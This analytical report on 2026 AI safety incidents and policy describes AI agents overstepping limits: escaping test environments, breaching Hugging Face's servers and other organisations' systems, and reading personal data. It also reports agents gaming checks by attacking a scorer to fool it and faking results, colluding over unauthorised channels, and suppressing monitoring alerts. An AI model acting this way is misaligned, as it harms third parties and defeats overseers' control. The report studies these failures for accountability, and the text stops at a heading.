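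Google says Argon raised the number of code changes submitted by AI agents inside the company by more than 35% and cut the share the company had to undo by nearly a third (Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). Chrome engineers used it to restructure hundreds of files. Google published these results when it opened access to paying customers, so some of the work almost certainly happened while the model was restricted.

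Much less is known about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether its staff have used the model since the cancellation. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower one for models that stay inside the company. But OpenAI suspended tool use by its most capable models in late September, after another model got around its internet restrictions.

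In November, Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has not said how many models the hold covers, and the hold doesn't stop its own staff from using them.

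## Public safeguards and internal testing: the Hugging Face attack

A model can do harm during a company's own tests even if the company never releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI sold the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, with protections that the tested version lacked. The attack raises the question of whether visible safeguards on products drew attention away from less protected work inside the company.

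### What OpenAI was testing, and which protections were off

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

OpenAI's public products have classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. The company switched them off for ExploitGym because they would have hidden what the models could do. If a model could solve 60 of 100 tasks but a classifier blocked all but 5 of its attempts, the model would score at most 5, and OpenAI would learn little about what a criminal could do with a jailbreak.

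The tested versions also ran without the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's coding products to stay within bounds, and without a second model to review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's reasoning monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these tests either.

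A monitor that only alerts staff still lets the model attempt every task, so the need for accurate scores doesn't explain the missing monitors. OpenAI's explanation is that its monitoring had focused on internal coding work rather than research. The overhead of monitoring, which OpenAI reported as about 20%, may also have played a part.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's standard set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

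ExploitGym was a safety measure, because OpenAI used the results to design protections for its products, but the testing also exposed another company to an attack.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
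| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

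Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

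In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI, however, says its own alert of 19 July started the investigation, though it needed information from Hugging Face to confirm the link.

The earlier warnings matter more than who made the final connection. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have".

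### OpenAI's assurances beside the findings

California says OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them safely. The table compares the state's paraphrase of these assurances with OpenAI's later account.

| Assurance, as California describes it | What OpenAI reported in August |
|---|---|
| Robust monitoring of its models | Reasoning monitors did not run on these tests, and staff let a test continue after an alert in June |
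| Test environments strong enough to contain the models | Agents reached the internet in May and again in July, partly through previously unknown flaws |
| Strict control and constant oversight of experiments | A team saw forbidden internet access in May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication |

The exact wording of the assurances matters. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents, so it could perhaps have truthfully said "we monitor our models", but not "we monitor every test".

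METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

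The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, but they reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

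The independent firms did not review the incidents in May or OpenAI's planned repairs. They confirmed what the agents did in July, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May comes from OpenAI. That account is more believable because it is unflattering, but it may be incomplete. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

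### Did safeguards on products draw attention away?

Before the attack, much of the outside attention was on releases. In 2023 companies promised the White House that they would test models before releasing them, and California's SB 53 did not cover this attack. After the attack, some officials still described the danger as a matter of release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, although the company had used the prototype only in internal tests.

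The GPT-5.3-Codex system card is evidence against the deflection explanation, which assumes that OpenAI used its product safeguards to keep people from looking at its internal work. OpenAI acknowledged in the card in February, five months before the attack, that its internal monitoring could not prevent harm. A company trying to hide this weakness would be unlikely to publish it.

A more ordinary explanation is that companies face pressure from customers, journalists and safety policies to protect their products, while few outsiders ask about a particular internal test. Safeguards would then accumulate around products without anyone planning to distract the public. Trial and error also explains part of the failure, since the agents exploited flaws nobody had known about. It is a weaker excuse for what happened after late May, when OpenAI already had evidence that its isolation was failing.

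The kind of decoupling depends on what OpenAI's internal policies required. If they required monitoring of these tests and staff skipped it, there was a gap between policy and practice. If they required strong safeguards only on products, OpenAI could have followed them fully and still failed to protect the public, which would be a gap between means and ends. California alleges a gap between policy and practice, while OpenAI's account is closer to a gap between means and ends. The policies in force in June 2026 would help settle which it was.

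Besides pausing some training, OpenAI has since changed its rules for internal work. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. These measures are substantive if staff follow them, but OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts shows that monitoring alone isn't enough.

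### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His claims are allegations that OpenAI disputes.

The state brings its first claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the complaint as accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public.

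The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI can reply that testing models for hacking ability helps protect the public, but the state objects to doing so without adequate safeguards.

The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, cites the complaint for a figure of 27 publicly disclosed incidents, which would mean more than 50 were not made public. The total is weak evidence of severity, however, and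 IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The complaint's introduction doesn't name the policies. OpenAI's timeline partly supports the second allegation, because OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service. But it had made repairs in between and may have thought they were enough.

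Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that California wants the court to order OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would total $400,000, a trivial amount for the company. If it counted each of a million people misled by one statement as a separate violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each entity.

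According to the Associated Press, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint calls those exchanges stonewalling and says OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

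Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling or further filing had been reported by then.

### How a lawsuit can make a safety statement costly

A company can often choose whether to tell the public how it isolates its tests. If it makes a misleading statement about this, the state can argue under the Unfair Competition Law that the statement is a fraudulent business practice, even if no law required the company to make it.

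Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assurance about monitoring brings a company 30 in customers' trust, real monitoring costs 20, and losing a lawsuit over a false assurance costs 100. A company that monitors its tests gains 10. A company that only claims to do so gains 30 minus its expected legal loss:

- With a 10% chance of losing in court, it gains 30 − 10 = 20, so bluffing pays better than monitoring.
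- With a 30% chance, it gains 30 − 30 = 0, so monitoring pays better.

The two choices are equal at 20%. Above that level, the assurance starts to work as a costly signal, because it mainly hurts a company that doesn't do what it claims.

In practice, the chance of exposure may be low. The attack on Hugging Face became public because the company noticed and announced it. If an agent entered the systems of a less watchful organisation, evidence of it might never reach a court.

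Companies may also respond to the risk of lawsuits by making vaguer statements, such as "We take security seriously," that are almost impossible to disprove. This would not fully protect them, because the nuisance claim concerns what OpenAI did rather than what it told people, and a company that had promised nothing could still face such a claim.

### What a disclosure delay reveals

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public a day later, so seven of the eight days before disclosure were a failure of detection.

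An earlier incident in Australia took much longer to reach the public. IBTimes UK reports that California alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. A separate lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and cites news coverage from 23 September. If these are the same incident, the public learned of it about three months later.

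The two dates don't show when OpenAI discovered the access. If it found out only in September, that would indicate weak detection, because its monitoring had missed an intrusion involving sensitive data for months. If it already knew in August, that would indicate a lack of candour, because it published a long account of the Hugging Face attack without mentioning the government database. Outsiders need the date of discovery and the date OpenAI informed the Australian government to determine which happened.

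The access also happened before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the access promptly, it would have had another warning before it resumed hacking tests in July.

### Similar incidents at other companies

NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The first paragraph of their complaint gives four examples. Two of them, the Australian database and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, involved OpenAI. In the other two, Anthropic's models allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

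None of those four examples involved Google or Meta. The evidence against Google is weaker, because being named in a lawsuit doesn't establish that its agents attacked anyone.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents. The total includes cases where agents faked results, acted against users' intentions, or escaped from test environments. Many may therefore have been much less serious than the July attack.

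These incidents make it harder to attribute the problem entirely to OpenAI's "internal culture", as Bonta does. They also give some support to OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out, but Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

The number of known incidents is a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than a company that barely looks. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which could help them examine the earlier behaviour that the investigation at OpenAI left out.

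## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic later postponed a training run without citing any incident. Such pauses affect decisions that outsiders rarely see, and they delay a company in a close race, so they should be harder to dismiss as token gestures than a pledge or a report. But a company can also "pause" work that it wasn't ready to start, or halt one kind of training while using its chips and staff for another.

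### Four pauses compared

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). It began selling GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and there is no public record of whether the pauses delayed the launch.

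Four Anthropic models also got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated Reuters report. During hacking tests with an outside partner, someone had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. One model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings there and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. It then suspended some hacking tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic described the halt, which lasted several weeks, in a post on 31 August.

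OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September it said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed this to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents probing American government websites over the summer. Both the September incident and the summer ones could have contributed.

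| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 18 August | 31 August | By 25 September | 26 October (share filing) and 30 November (essay) |
| What stopped | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Higher-risk training environments and some hacking tests | Other training, testing and use of the most capable models with tools | The start of pretraining for the next model |
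| What continued | Sales of existing models | Sales of existing models | Sales of existing models, and the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol | Smaller research, safety work and sales |
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack | Break-ins during hacking tests | An agent that evaded an internet filter, or earlier probing of government sites | No incident, according to Amodei, but a higher standard for security and alignment |
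| Length | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Several weeks | Open-ended when announced | At least six weeks |
| Condition for restarting | None reported | None reported | OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Outside verification | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported, though a false statement in the filing carries legal risk |

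The companies made the first three pauses after failures, much as almost any factory would stop a machine after it injured someone. These pauses are evidence that the companies respond to failures, but weaker evidence that they would give up time to prevent one. Anthropic's later delay could be better evidence of commitment because no accident forced it. The delay is also harder to check, because Anthropic postponed a run whose start date it had never published instead of interrupting one already under way.

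### What Anthropic did with the extra weeks

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He wrote a second essay, dated 30 November, partly to describe how Anthropic was acting on that call. The company will postpone the training run again if its progress on security and alignment falls short in January.

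Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to recognise that moment, or to act on it.

Smaller research projects have continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that these projects will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. For example, if researchers use a six-week delay to find a way to shorten a 12-week run to ten weeks, the model will be only four weeks late. Anthropic has not estimated the size of this effect.

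Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the dozens of staff who had already moved to safety work came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. More than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. If those leaders stay in their new jobs after January, their absence could slow capability work for longer than the delay. If they return when pretraining begins, Anthropic will have given up much less, because a pretraining team has less to do while there is no large run.

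Much of the other work aimed to prevent theft of model weights. Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company is also replacing outside software with its own, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, because a single flaw that exposes the weights matters more than thousands of outdated settings.

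As part of its alignment work, Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. Mathur adds that it is also assessing whether major algorithmic advances are safe, and whether people can monitor the resulting models, before it uses those advances in training. These assessments could affect what the company builds long after the delay ends if Anthropic rejects an advance that would have made its models more capable.

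Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore drop them without breaking a promise.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build its successors

In one of the experiments, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. During that time staff can still use the model for security and safety research if they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. According to Mynavi News, the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model's properties. Amodei describes it as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people.

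The amount of work lost under the rule depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which staff can keep using. If the new model would make them 10% faster, they lose about 1.4 days of work by waiting 14 days. If it would make them twice as fast, they lose 14 days of work at the old pace. The loss is tiny for an ordinary improvement. It is largest when a model speeds up research most, which is sensible because that is also when people have most reason to examine the model first.

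The rule also leaves Anthropic to judge which models advance the frontier and when training is finished. A nearly finished version might be almost as useful as the final one, so researchers could get much of the benefit before the 14 days began unless the rule covered those versions too. The exemption for safety research is even harder to apply. If staff use the new model to write a better monitor for AI agents, the monitor makes the agents safer, but it may also let the company leave them working alone for longer, which speeds up capability research.

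Tech Trenches objects that nobody has been assigned to check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish that record. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether work counts as safety research, but he also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Tech Trenches calls that sentence the best argument against his rule. Amodei might well agree, since he makes the point to argue for a legal waiting period. A trial of the rule could still show whether two weeks is long enough to find anything, but only if Anthropic reports what its researchers found. The first results may be some time away, because the next large pretraining run won't begin before January.

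### The delay in the share prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to list its shares, is dated five weeks before the essay. Like every company's prospectus, it carries a warning, here on the cover, that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". This means that no official confirmed Anthropic's training schedule. Anthropic still has a reason to tell the truth, because investors who lose money can sue over a false statement.

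In the risk factors section of its filing, which Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier base model. It also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) summarised the disclosure on 19 November, the day the shares began trading, so buyers could have known about it.

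Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies share listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Warning investors about a problem puts a company in a better position if they sue, so a warning that safety work might slow the company down is weak evidence of anything. But a statement that Anthropic had already chosen to delay a particular run is a factual claim about its own conduct, which a former employee or an opposing lawyer could contradict with documents if it were false.

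EconoTimes and NDTV mention only theft as the filing's reason for the delay, while Amodei's essay adds alignment. The stated length also changed, from "more than a month" to "at least six weeks". Tech Trenches assumes that the filing and the essay describe the same delay, which is likely but not certain. If they do, Anthropic had decided on it by 26 October, before the run was due to start, and didn't invent it for the essay. The alignment work may have been a goal added later, or one that seemed less relevant to investors. If there were two delays, Anthropic has held back more training than Amodei's essay suggests.

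The essay's dates allow for a delay of anywhere from 32 days, if the run moved from 30 November to 1 January, to 91 days, if it moved from 1 November to 31 January. The shortest delay would be less than the promised six weeks. Without the original date, an outsider couldn't calculate the delay even after learning exactly when the run began.

According to the filing, Anthropic's founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the listing, although a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Outside investors therefore can't force the company to end the delay and start training, or to keep waiting.

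A month before the essay, Mowshowitz analyzed the filing and concluded that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from letting in embedded evaluators. He thought its central business plan was recursive self-improvement, which by his account Anthropic told investors it needed to keep up with rivals. The delay and the 14-day rule go a little further than he expected, but they don't change the plan he described. A company that expects to lose without faster self-improvement will find it hard to lengthen a 14-day wait.

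### What the delay may have cost

Anthropic's customers noticed very little, because the company kept releasing new models that autumn. Pretraining takes weeks or months, and a company must then refine and test the model before selling it, so a run postponed in November would mostly affect products and revenue in 2027. Tech Trenches correctly concludes that the products sold that quarter arrived on schedule, but they would have done so even if the delay was costly.

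A reader, Archimedes, raised a more difficult objection in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. The delay would then be an ordinary gap between large runs, described as a safety measure. The filing makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it, because a company could truthfully report that it had chosen to delay a run even if the delay barely changed its plans. An internal plan from before October that reserved computing power for pretraining in November would largely rule out this explanation.

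Amodei argues that pausing sacrifices a lot because the gaps between competitors are narrow, including an American lead over Chinese models that he puts at rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. It may also give up as much progress as a 12-week pause would have a year earlier, since METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

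But a delay is less of a competitive disadvantage when rivals are delayed too. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, who generally defends Anthropic, noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. He also suspected that American companies had become less worried about Chinese competitors, which were finding it harder to train their models on the answers of American ones. If he is right, Anthropic risked relatively little by waiting in November. Its decision could still have been sincere, and a company could reasonably take more care when the risk of falling behind was lower. But the delay would then be weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if OpenAI were about to overtake it.

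RogerDearnaley's main argument was that the delay came with several other costly steps, including the transfer of staff. Together these are more convincing than the delay alone, because faking all of them would involve hundreds of people. But the steps probably cost less together than they would separately. Moving pretraining staff disrupts less work while pretraining is on hold, and stronger security protects a valuable commercial secret as well as the public. According to NDTV, Anthropic cited protecting its intellectual property as a reason for the delay. A company with no special interest in safety would also want to protect an expensive model, though it might not have postponed training to do so.

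He also used the argument from competition to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. In his example, AI development has an 80% chance of going well if the careful company leads and 60% if a rival does. But the company making the argument estimates both percentages itself, and every frontier company can believe that it is the careful one.

Tech Trenches finds the timing of Anthropic's 2026 warnings suspicious because each came close to a product launch or a financing event. But there were so many of these events that a warning could hardly have avoided them. From 22 September to 30 November, no day was more than 17 days from a model launch, the share filing or the listing. Tech Trenches's comparison of the new delay with an earlier pledge is more useful. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. The new delay doesn't depend on rivals, but Anthropic still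 decides when it ends.

Anthropic probably postponed a run that it had seriously considered starting in November. If so, the delay counts as substantive, because it changed a training decision. It is much less clear whether the delay was expensive.

### The share price on 30 November

Reports of how Anthropic's shares reacted to the essay differ because they describe different times of day. Tech Trenches reported a rise of about 7% in the morning. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, gave the whole day's gain as $14.57, or 15.9%, to a closing price of $106.45. The previous close was therefore $91.88, so the morning's rise would have taken the shares to about $98, roughly $8 below where they closed.

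As Tech Trenches noted, index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes at the close. They prefer to buy near the closing price, which the index uses. Other traders know this and may buy earlier in the day to sell to the funds. This buying would have tended to raise the price even if Amodei had published nothing.

Measuring the essay's effect requires subtracting the effect of these purchases, and nobody knows how much the purchases raised the shares. The shares rose 15.9% in total. If the purchases alone would have raised them by 10%, all the other news added about six percentage points. If the purchases would have raised them by 20%, the other news lowered them by about four. The rise therefore doesn't support Tech Trenches' conclusion that investors did not see six weeks as a cost.

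Researchers often deal with such problems by estimating how a stock normally moves with the market and comparing that with its movement on the day of the news. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, far too few for such an estimate, and had been volatile. According to EconoTimes, they opened on 19 November at about $111, 34% above the listing price of $83. Even after the jump on 30 November, they closed below that opening price.

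Amodei also wrote in his essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that this passage attracted attention and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. Investors who concluded that Claude could replace commercial software had a reason to buy Anthropic's shares that was unrelated to the delay. The delay was hardly news, since investors could have read about it in the prospectus in October.

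### Attempts to pause together

A company that pauses alone can't be sure anyone will follow. AI company employees had addressed this problem in July, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can see things that rival companies can't, such as whether a large run has started. Jacob Young, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, expected that someone inside Anthropic would blow the whistle if the company used its announcement as cover to race ahead. Whistleblowing offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against a delay that requires little sacrifice, because employees would have nothing illegal or false to report.

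In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross. They would apply until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour "achieves a certain concrete milestone", as Asianet Newsable quotes him. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text:

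perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Developers can calculate perplexity during pretraining, so a limit on it could stop a run before it produced a finished model. Most of the companies' existing thresholds depend on testing what a model can do, which takes longer and requires more judgement. Sam Altman supported the idea and said that OpenAI was being very open about its pretraining progress.

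Comparing perplexity across companies would take care, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/8. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 8. If the second splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it is no better at predicting the word. Developers would need to use the same test text and correct for this difference. Later training and better tools can make a model much more dangerous without lowering its perplexity, which is presumably why Pachocki also wanted other measurements.

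A shared measure would help only if companies are willing to stop when others do. Two companies might each value a joint pause at 3, a race at 1 and pausing alone at 0. If continuing while the other pauses is worth 2, each will pause once it is sure the other has, and reliable measurements could provide that assurance. If it is worth 4, each does better by continuing even when it knows the other has stopped. A joint pause would then last only if there were a penalty for breaking it, and Asianet Newsable's account of the proposal includes none.

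Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader appeal on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, asking every frontier company to commit to never building a superintelligence that it could not control. Tech Trenches complains that they gave no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Pachocki's proposal at least names something that companies could measure, but it would need a numerical limit before anyone could tell whether a company had crossed it.

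In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes Dario's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks even a successful agreement among American companies would be too short. He believes that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Because this plan uses an American pause to start negotiations, it can work only if China can see that the pause happened.

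## What companies ask of lawmakers

If companies adopt voluntary measures to avoid regulation, they would probably cite those measures when lawmakers propose binding rules. OpenAI did something close to this in 2025. But companies have also cited their own safety policies as proof that a law would be workable, and by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking Congress for mandatory rules.

### California's bills of 2024 and 2025

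SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have barred developers of the most expensive models from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. The Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce this ban. The bill would also have required these developers to write and follow a safety protocol.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to its sponsor, Scott Wiener, that the federal government should handle AI's risks to national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta worried about the bill's effect on developers who publish their models' weights and can't control what others do with them. These objections would apply whether or not the companies had safety policies of their own, so they are weak evidence of deflection.

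Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it to drop a planned state agency and penalise developers mainly after a catastrophe, when a court could consider how good their protocols had been. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Amodei's argument that the "nascency" of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The legislature adopted many of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In support of the bill, he noted that the protocols it required resembled policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had. The amended version gave the state less power to act before anyone was hurt.

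Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of its "far-reaching provisions", according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. Wiener followed it in 2025 with SB 53, which makes companies publish and follow safety frameworks but gives the state no power to block a release. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote, again noting that it would formalise what leading companies already did.

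OpenAI's approach that year was much closer to what deflection predicts. In March, Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, sent the White House a proposal for AI companies to partner voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI bills. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both are voluntary, although the European code helps companies comply with a binding law. Axios (2025) reported a similar change of tone among top AI companies, which had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China.

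Google did not campaign publicly for SB 53, and Chamber of Progress, a trade group it helps fund, lobbied against the bill. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

| Bill | Company | Position | Use of voluntary measures | Change it sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | As an argument for the bill | Less enforcement before harm, no new agency |
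| SB 1047 | OpenAI | Opposed | Not its main argument | Leave the matter to the federal government |
| SB 1047 | Google and Meta | Opposed | Not their main argument | Meta wanted protection for open models |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Endorsed | As an argument for the bill | None as a condition of its endorsement |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | No endorsement before passage | As a substitute for state compliance | Accept the European code or a federal agreement |

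### OpenAI's reversal in 2026

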